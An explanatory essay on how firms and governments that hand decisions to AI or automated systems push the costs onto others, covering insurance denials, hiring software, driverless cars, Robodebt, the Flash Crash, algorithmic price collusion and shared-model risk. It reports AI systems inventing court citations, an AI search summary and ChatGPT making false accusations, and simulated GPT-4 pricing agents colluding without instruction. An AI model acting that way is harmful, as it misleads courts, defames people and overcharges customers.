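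The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained about 120 cases in late May 2025 and more than 700 by December 2025.

Some of this increase comes from better detection. Charlotin had only recently started the database, so he was still finding older cases, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned what to look for. But better detection is unlikely to explain most of a sixfold rise in about seven months. Lawyers have long looked up the cases their opponents cite, and a case that doesn't exist is easier to notice than a subtle misreading of a real one.

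Rising use probably explains more, and it makes the effect of the sanctions hard to judge. If the number of filings drafted with AI had grown tenfold while cases grew sixfold, the rate of detected inventions per AI-drafted filing would have fallen by 40%. Sanctions might then have made most lawyers more careful even as the total rose. Charlotin's database can't show whether this happened because it counts court decisions, not all filings drafted with AI. Many of the cases also involve people who represented themselves, who have no license to lose and may never have heard of the sanctions.

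A fine may not be enough to make lawyers check an AI's citations. Suppose that checking the citations in a filing takes two hours, worth $300 each, that the AI invents a case in 5% of filings, and that the court notices half the time. A lawyer who doesn't check has a 2.5% chance of being caught, so a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $125, much less than the $600 that checking costs. Checking is financially worthwhile only if getting caught costs the lawyer more than $24,000, including lost clients and damage to the lawyer's reputation. For a lawyer who believes that the AI invents cases in only 1% of filings, that threshold rises to $120,000.

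## Which high-value decisions cost mainly other people when they go wrong?

A judge can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case because the lawyer filed the mistake with the court. Most automated decisions that hurt other people are harder to catch. When an insurer refuses care, an employer screens out an applicant or a car hits a pedestrian, the firm pays for the harm only if a victim, a court or a regulator forces it to.

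### Refusing to pay for nursing care

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the American health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. The insurer often has to approve a patient's move from a hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility in advance, which is called prior authorization.

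Refusing these requests saves insurers a lot of money. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the average cost of a skilled nursing facility stay at about $14,650 in 2022, against $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. At those traditional Medicare prices, an insurer saves about $12,700 each time it sends someone home instead. CVS, another large insurer, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. It later shelved a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

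UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to an internal committee's minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

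The pandemic may explain some of the increase, since insurers relaxed some requirements and then restored them. But UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, before the pandemic began. The subcommittee did not establish how many refusals came from software rather than people. A company spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, said the subcommittee's staff had mischaracterized the company's clinical practices.

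In November 2023 the families of two dead members sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program made by its subsidiary naviHealth. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports their claims that the program compares a patient with a database of 6 million others to predict when care should end, and that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the prediction. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, allegedly lost his coverage after two and a half weeks of therapy. His family says he paid about $150,000 for care before he died a year later.

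A naviHealth spokesman said nH Predict is only a guide and does not decide coverage, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. If he is right, UnitedHealth has not delegated the decision. The families argue that staff had to follow the program's advice, which would make human approval a formality.

The families also allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly challenged one. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower.

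The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has better figures. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers' decisions on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests.

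| Result | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Refused | 1,200 |
| Refused and appealed | 216 |
| Reversed on appeal | 205 |
| Refused and never appealed | 984 |
| Refusals that stand | 995 |

The insurers themselves later judged 17% of the refusals to be wrong. Nobody reviewed the 984 that went unchallenged, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

Most of the savings depend on those 984. If each refusal that stands saves $12,700, the insurers save about $12.6 million. If every patient appealed and won as often as those who actually appealed, only 60 refusals would stand and the savings would fall to about $760,000. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use those predictions to avoid wrongful refusals, or to find patients it could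 refuse without losing an appeal.

Some refusals are correct and save money without hurting the patient. The Senate staff cite studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving the hospital and did at least as well as other patients, though these studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier. The high rate of reversals therefore doesn't prove that automation did more harm than good. But HHS OIG found that refusal rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain that whole gap. NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, against 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal.

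Leaving the insurer doesn't help a patient who needs a bed this week. The main enrollment period runs from October 15 to December 7, according to FOX 9's *Fairview sues UnitedHealthcare over 'inaccurate information' on Medicare Advantage plans*. Most people need this care after a fall or stroke they couldn't have foreseen when they chose a plan. They also can't easily compare insurers' refusal rates, because insurers don't have to report them by type of care.

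Patients can sue, but lawsuits are slow. In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the families' claims but kept those for breach of contract and bad faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claims matter because the plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. That promise was also why the court let the families demand documents about nH Predict, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. Other members had less success in July 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled that federal law barred a state-law challenge to UnitedHealthcare's marketing of its plans, according to Hilton (2026) in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*.

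The families now argue that members overpaid for their plans because software replaced the promised review. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), UnitedHealth sought to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent a court from awarding damages based on a price that a regulator has approved. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the company to add this defense and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied liability and noted that the court had not certified a class. Nearly three years after the families sued, no court has found that UnitedHealth did anything wrong or ordered it to pay damages over nH Predict.

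Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 bar these insurers from letting an algorithm replace an assessment of the individual patient. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited these numbers in a July letter to the company and wrote that "little has changed". The June 2024 figure comes from only five months after the rules began, so it can't show whether they worked later. UnitedHealthcare says it is reducing the burden of prior authorization.

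### Rejecting job applicants

An employer that lets software reject applicants saves the time its staff would have spent reading their applications. In the federal lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, the software company Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period in dispute, which began in September 2020. If recruiters paid $30 an hour had spent a minute reading each one, it would have cost the employers about $550 million.

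Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection allegedly reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which would suggest nobody had read his application. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers control their own hiring decisions.

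A job applicant rejected by hiring software may face the same software when he applies elsewhere, because many employers use it. He also can't see how it ranked him against other applicants, so he has little chance of proving discrimination on his own.

An employer whose AI system rejects a good applicant, like a bank that turns away a good borrower, may never notice the mistake, and it loses very little if it hires someone almost as good. Suppose the new employee is worth $2,000 a year less to the firm, and the rejected applicant spends three more months looking for a job that pays $5,000 a month. The applicant loses $15,000. Society loses less than that, because someone else got the job sooner, but the system may keep rejecting the same kind of applicant.

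In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Without such a theory, employers and the software's maker could blame each other. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and in July she included applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. The 2025 orders were about who could join the lawsuit and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

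### False statements about strangers

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says an AI-written summary above Google's search results contained a false report that the state's attorney general was suing it. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the company claims this cost it $24 million in sales in 2024 and is seeking $110 million. AI Central's *The coverage gap* puts the claimed loss at $25 million and reports that customers allegedly canceled contracts after seeing the summary.

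Wolf River can't protect itself by leaving Google, because the harm comes from what other people read there. Those people could switch to another search engine, but a customer who believes the summary cancels his contract with Wolf River and sees no reason to switch.

Google saves money by not checking summaries before it publishes them, and having people check them would be impractical at the scale of a search engine. The company said it corrected the error quickly after learning of it. Correcting errors this way leaves the checking to the people the summaries describe, who may find out only after losing business.

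A lawsuit is difficult to win even when the statement is plainly false. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation did not believe it, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. Wolf River has a better case if it can prove that the summary drove customers away.

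### A permit and a verdict

A pedestrian has no contract with the company whose car hits her. She can sue, but the company may treat her compensation as a small cost of a large business. Cases involving Cruise and Tesla show two ways to make such injuries more expensive for the company.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

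California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also agreed to pay federal and state authorities about $2.1 million over its incomplete or false reports. These payments were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when GM stopped funding the taxi business. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could not carry passengers in California without a driver, no matter how much it paid in damages. Within days of losing them, Cruise halted its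 driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023.

The suspension was only one reason GM gave up. GM also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident doesn't prove that Cruise had delegated driving too early, since the company had reported fewer collisions per mile than human drivers in its first million driverless miles. Suspending a service that is safer than human drivers may cause more injuries than it prevents. But California could stop Cruise without giving up driverless taxis, because Waymo, a rival, kept its permits and continued to expand.

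In the Tesla case, a person was still in the driver's seat. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Florida when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through the end of a road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

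In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury valued the victims' harm at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and had accepted responsibility. The company said it would appeal.

| | Cruise | Tesla |
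|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the main penalty | A state regulator | A jury |
| Time from the injury to the penalty | 22 days | More than six years |
| Direct cost to the company | Less than $15 million | About $243 million, if it survives appeal |
| Effect on the business | No driverless service in California | Tesla could continue selling cars with Autopilot |

The verdict is nearly six times the jury's estimate of Tesla's share of the harm. If such verdicts were typical, Tesla would pay for its full share of the harm from similar crashes even if only about one victim in six won. But some victims will never reach a jury. According to the *Washington Post*, the victims' lawyers in this case needed an outside expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

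The $243 million verdict equals about a quarter of 1% of Tesla's 2024 revenue. The threat of many similar verdicts may be enough to change a company's behavior, but a regulator had pushed Tesla to change Autopilot before this one. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

### Public benefits

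A government agency has no competitors, and people who depend on its benefits can't get them from another government. Two of the worst known cases of automation in public benefits used far simpler technology than today's AI. Australia used a fixed rule, while the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which families to investigate.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015. The government compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match, its computers spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

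Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation spread her income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 every two weeks, so some of her benefits were treated as an overpayment. She then had to prove the government wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

The Australian government expected to save more than A$1 billion. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Two mothers told a later royal commission that the debts had contributed to their sons' suicides.

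People could appeal, and some won. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal his decisions to the level where they would have become public, and it kept using the method on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government canceled her debt before the court could rule. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded that such a debt was unlawful. It also stopped basing debts on averaged income alone.

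The government later refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers, including some of the victims, funded these payments, and the officials who designed and defended the scheme paid nothing toward them.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to select which childcare benefit applications staff should check, and for years the score took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then made the decisions, and they often demanded a whole year's benefits back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros.

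Dutch parents could sue, but the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019. A lawyer who represented some of the families, two members of parliament and several journalists kept pursuing the matter until December 2020, when a parliamentary inquiry condemned what had happened. The government resigned the following month and offered each affected parent at least €30,000. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, which only moved money from one part of the state to another.

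Voters can punish a government for schemes like these, as customers can punish a firm. But voters also weigh many other issues in an election, and the people who lost benefits were a small minority of voters. Governments may even gain support by looking tough on fraud, as long as most voters believe the accused are guilty.

### Decisions whose failure could be catastrophic

A company might one day let an AI system control a power grid, run a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, or develop a more powerful AI system with little supervision. Even if a serious failure ruined the company, its losses could be only a small part of the total harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses catastrophic risk as one of the harms that AI can impose on outsiders.

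This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm worth W that causes harm H pays at most W / H of the harm. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could gain $20 billion a year by delegating a decision to AI, with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The firm would pay for at most 1% of that harm.

The expected harm to everyone is $100 billion a year, five times the gain, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion. The firm gains by delegating whenever the yearly risk is below 2%, while society gains only if the risk is below 0.02%. If the risk halved every year, the firm would start delegating between six and seven years too soon.

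Something similar happened with nuclear power. Shares in the Tokyo Electric Power Company were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. In 2016 Japan's industry ministry estimated the total cost of the disaster at ¥21.5 trillion. Even if the shareholders had lost their whole investment, they would have covered only about 16% of that. The state took control of the company in 2012 and kept it operating so that its future earnings could pay more of the cost.

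People may fear ruin far more than this calculation assumes. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company can't treat a small chance of losing it like a modest annual fee. But in the example, the people in charge would give up the $20 billion gain only if they considered the firm's ruin at least 20 times as bad as losing its $1 trillion value. Investors who own shares across the economy have another reason for caution, because a catastrophe would destroy their other investments too. But they rarely decide when a company deploys a system, and they may not know the risk.

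Fear of ruin did not stop Knight Capital's managers from leaving dangerous code on a server. It was also too weak to protect the Fukushima nuclear plant. In 2008 the power company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the plant, far higher than its defenses could withstand, but managers asked for more study instead of building a higher wall.

The people who make the decision may also fear for their own lives and families, unlike those in charge of Robodebt or a refused insurance claim, who were never in danger. That fear should restrain anyone who believes a system has a 10% chance of killing everybody, however much money is at stake.

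Personal fear restrains people less when the risk looks small. American loggers face roughly a 0.1% risk of dying at work each year, and they accept it for ordinary wages. The US government values small reductions in the risk of death at about $13 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth about $13,000 to the person facing it. An executive who values her life at 100 times that rate would still accept the risk for $1.3 million a year. But if the disaster would kill everyone, a 0.1% risk means 8 million expected deaths.

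Whether she is afraid depends on how large she thinks the risk is. People who think it is high are more likely to refuse the job or resign, which leaves the decision to people who worry less. If she expects a rival to take the same risk whatever she does, refusing makes her only a little safer, while her company gives up the whole gain.

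## What happens when the harm comes from many firms' systems together?

In the cases so far, the system that caused the harm belonged to one firm or public body, so a court could at least name who should pay. Some harm appears only when many firms delegate decisions to AI at once. Each system may do exactly what its owner wants while the market as a whole does worse.

### The Flash Crash

American shares were already down on May 6, 2010, because investors were worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

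High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first and then resold them, often to one another, which raised trading volume. The selling program responded to higher volume by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010). It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, which is 9% of a market trading 30,000 a minute. If traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would sell 5,400 a minute, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

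By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Share indices, already down more than 4%, had fallen another 5% to 6% in minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

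Some shares kept falling after the index had started to recover, partly because of stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes trades at a penny and at $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes", which market makers had posted only because they were obliged to quote some price. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

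### Who caused it, and who lost money?

The regulators' account puts the selling program at the start of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders reacted to price changes the same way during the crash as before it. Together with slower market makers, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. The regulators based part of their account on an early draft of this research, so the two are not independent.

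Other researchers blame a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line. One study found that half of the sell orders from the fund's program were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Nanex, a market data company, had earlier argued that the program never sold aggressively. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large automated orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Prosecutors said his orders had added to the pressure on prices that afternoon, but he had used the same trick on many days without a crash.

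Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That is probably right, and it makes correction by the market difficult. The mutual fund company had sold a similar number of contracts before, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours. On May 6 it used a simpler program and finished in about 19 minutes. That program was a worse choice, but its effect depended on how nervous traders were and on what thousands of other programs were doing. This means p in the basic test was partly outside the firm's control, and the firm could not have measured it by testing the program alone.

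The losses were spread widely. About 2 billion shares, worth $56 billion, were traded between 2:40 and 3:00. If they sold for an average of 3% below their price half an hour later, the sellers lost about $1.7 billion and the buyers gained as much. More than 98% of the shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices, so most individual losses were modest. According to the SEC, the exchanges canceled trades only if the price was at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose stop-loss order sold $10,000 of shares at a 59% discount had to accept $4,100.

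Knight Capital's shareholders paid for its error because Knight was left holding the unwanted shares. The fund company in 2010 probably got poor prices for its contracts, but it didn't compensate anyone else, and regulators didn't bring a case against it over the sale. In their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC already expected the exchanges to propose trading pauses for individual shares, which no single trading firm could have introduced, however much it had learned.

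### Prices that rise without an agreement

Everyone could see that something had gone wrong in the Flash Crash, but when pricing software keeps prices high, the firms using it see only better profits. Most countries ban competitors from agreeing to fix prices, though software may produce much the same result without an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how this can happen in a simulated market. Each firm's program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices all the firms charged in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest score, but early on it often tries others at random. After each round, it adjusts that price's score using the profit it just made and the profit it can expect given the new prices. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they can communicate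 only through prices.

With two firms, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned that undercutting brings a brief gain followed by a price war. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them ignore future profits, prices fell close to the competitive level.

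Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The programs kept 64% of the extra profit with three firms and 56% with four.

A real market differs from the simulation, in which all the firms used the same kind of program and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that prices can fall to competitive levels if a program also works out what it would have earned from the prices it did not try. High prices therefore depend on how the programs are designed, and a firm has little reason to choose a design that earns it less.

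The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

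According to the first version of the study, from 2020, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by an average of 9%, but only if they had competitors nearby. The pattern in areas with two stations is more revealing:

| Stations using the software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One of the two | No significant change |
| Both | +28% |

If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, a station with no nearby rival should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs, or the people setting them, gradually learned not to compete. They can't have learned exactly as the simulated programs did, because even at 20 price changes a day, a year contains only about 7,000 rounds, which is too few. The findings also depend on whether the researchers correctly identified the stations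 that had adopted the software. To try to separate its effect from other local changes, they used each brand's general rate of adoption.

Large language models may not need this long period of learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like Calvano's. The agents soon charged more than competing firms would, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. A manager could write the first kind of instruction without intending to fix prices.

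These results also came from simulated markets with matching agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that high prices were harder to sustain when the agents differed in patience or in the data they could see. Real competitors often differ in both, but they will differ less if they all buy the same product from one supplier.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a similar effect in simulated financial markets. Its AI traders had private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up and leaves less profit for everyone, so the group earns more if each member trades cautiously. In calmer markets, the traders became cautious because they learned that trading aggressively would make the others do the same. In noisier markets, a trader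 that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to abandon the strategy for good. Because all the traders made this mistake, they all became too cautious and profited from it.

Sisodia notes that this required no communication or intent. The traders' extra profit came from other investors, and prices became less informative about what assets were worth. The second way especially counts against the idea that markets punish bad software, because a flaw in how the agents learned made their owners richer.

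High prices partly transfer money from customers to firms, so they don't automatically make delegation premature in the sense used here. Suppose software raises the price of a product from $10 to $12, the product costs $8 to make, and sales fall from 100 to 90. Customers lose about $190 and the firm gains $160, so society is $30 worse off. If the software also saves more than $30 in staff time, society gains overall, even though customers are still $190 worse off. The firm profits in both cases, so it has no reason to stop using the software.

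Customers can't easily escape the harm by switching if the other sellers use similar software. Firms that copy each other could spread caution through a market, but here they spread the harm, as the German petrol stations did.

Courts can punish this kind of pricing more easily when firms share private data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to limits on using such data, without admitting wrongdoing. Those limits would not affect a program that reads competitors' prices from a public website and learns that undercutting them is unprofitable.

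### Automation that removes the customers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, first published in March 2026 and revised in June, models a harm that even the delegating firms would like to avoid. In this model, described earlier, the firms share a loss of revenue because the workers they lay off are also customers.

This example restates the paper's abstract numbers in dollars. Each firm has 1,000 workers who each earn $100,000 a year. An AI system can do a worker's job for $30,000, so each replacement saves $70,000 before the cost of fitting the system into the business. That cost is almost nothing for the easiest job and rises steadily to $100,000 for the hardest.

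A worker who loses the job recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits and loses the other $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. Competing firms share that loss evenly, so the firm that cut the job loses $17,500 of revenue if there are two firms and $3,500 if there are ten.

Each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting in the next system uses up what is left of the saving. In general,

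share of jobs automated = (saving − lost demand / number of firms) / cost of automating the hardest job.

With two firms this is (70,000 − 17,500) / 100,000, or 52.5%. Firms that wanted the highest total profit would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%. The profits and lost incomes in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

| | Firms act together | Two competing firms | Ten competing firms |
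|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales that the firm counts, per job | $35,000 | $17,500 | $3,500 |
| Jobs automated | 35% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| Rise in profit per firm, compared with no automation | $6.1 million | $4.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Income lost by each firm's workers | $24.5 million | $36.8 million | $46.6 million |

Ten competing firms automate nearly twice as many jobs as they would if they decided together, and each gives up about four-fifths of the profit it could have made. Their workers also lose far more. More competition makes the result worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost demand, which is the internalized share for this kind of harm. With pricing software, more competitors reduced the harm, so breaking up large firms could reduce the harm from pricing software but worsen the harm from automation.

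As in the earlier example of two rivals, a firm that held back alone would only make itself worse off. If five of the ten made a binding agreement to act as one, they would automate 52.5% of their jobs, while the other five would still automate 66.5% and benefit from the extra demand. The failure of the weakest firms doesn't solve the problem either, because the survivors face the same choice and new firms can enter.

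Better AI increases the excess if it lets a worker's replacement produce more. Each firm expects the extra output to win customers from its rivals, but when all the firms expand together, none of them gains customers from the others. But according to the paper, customers would also get more for their money, so better AI doesn't necessarily make society poorer overall.

Its remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the demand that rivals lose as a result. With ten firms, the tax would be $31,500 a job, and firms would stop automating at 35%. A tax on profits would not change how much they automate during the transition, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation.

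### How much of the layoff trap is real?

The model assumes identical firms in one industry over one period, with fixed wages. In its basic version, the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Relaxing several of these assumptions would change the size of the problem, and relaxing some could remove it.

The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is hard to accept for any single industry. Few car workers, for example, spend half their pay on cars. If the share were 5%, lost demand would be only $3,500 per automated job. Ten firms would then automate about 70% of jobs, close to the joint optimum of 66.5%, and the trap would almost disappear. The paper argues that looking at one industry understates the harm, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. That is a fair point, but the claim is then about the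 whole economy, and its other assumptions have to hold there.

One of these assumptions is that laid-off workers don't fully recover their lost income. If they did, the excess automation would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Past technology often created new kinds of work. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff attributes much of his colleagues' calm to a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which only people can invent new tasks. He doubts this will remain true now that AI helps to design products. His own model also predicts too little demand eventually, but for a different reason. In it, better software first raises the pay of the people who write it. Later generations then have to compete with the software already written, which leaves them too poor to save.

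If the owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, automation with ten firms would fall only slightly, from 66.5% to 64%, according to the paper's formula. Falling wages could help more, since firms save less by replacing lower-paid workers. But they would eliminate the excess automation completely only if pay fell to the cost of the AI, $30,000 in the example, which would do little to help workers.

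The most serious objection is that lower interest rates would offset the lost spending. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. The extra saving normally pushes interest rates down, which encourages other people to borrow and invest until total spending recovers, though the money goes to different businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts this argument for an economy without frictions. It says the harm is real when interest rates are too close to zero to fall further, or when laid-off workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The first condition did not hold in the United States at the end of 2025, when the Federal Reserve's target was between 3.5% and 3.75%. The second is common, but the paper leaves a full model of the economy to later work.

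So far the data show little sign of the trap. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, roughly 5%. According to the paper, the trap would show up as falling profits in the industries replacing the most workers, but layoffs are not yet large enough to cause this. For now, the model describes a way profitable automation could go wrong, and the size of the danger depends mostly on how quickly people find new work.

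### Many firms, one model

When many firms rely on the same few AI models, they can make the same mistakes at the same time. For example, ten banks might each use a model that has a 5% chance each year of making a serious error in judging loans. If the banks use unrelated models, the chance that at least five of them have such an error in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1 in 20.

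Each bank's risk is 5% in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own accounts has no reason to choose a different model. If the popular model is slightly better, with a risk of 4%, each bank benefits from switching to it. The harm to borrowers and the rest of the financial system could still be much greater when all the banks stop lending at the same time.

Financial authorities repeatedly warned about this in 2025. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms relying on the same few underlying models might take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making price falls worse. In its October report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, pointed to dependence on a few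 suppliers. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board gave a similar warning in December.

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the country's financial regulators for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, it asked them to run AI-specific stress tests. It also criticized the government for not yet using its powers to bring major cloud and AI suppliers under direct supervision.

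These are mostly warnings. None of these bodies identified a financial crisis that shared AI models had caused. The evidence for the separate steps of the argument is mixed.

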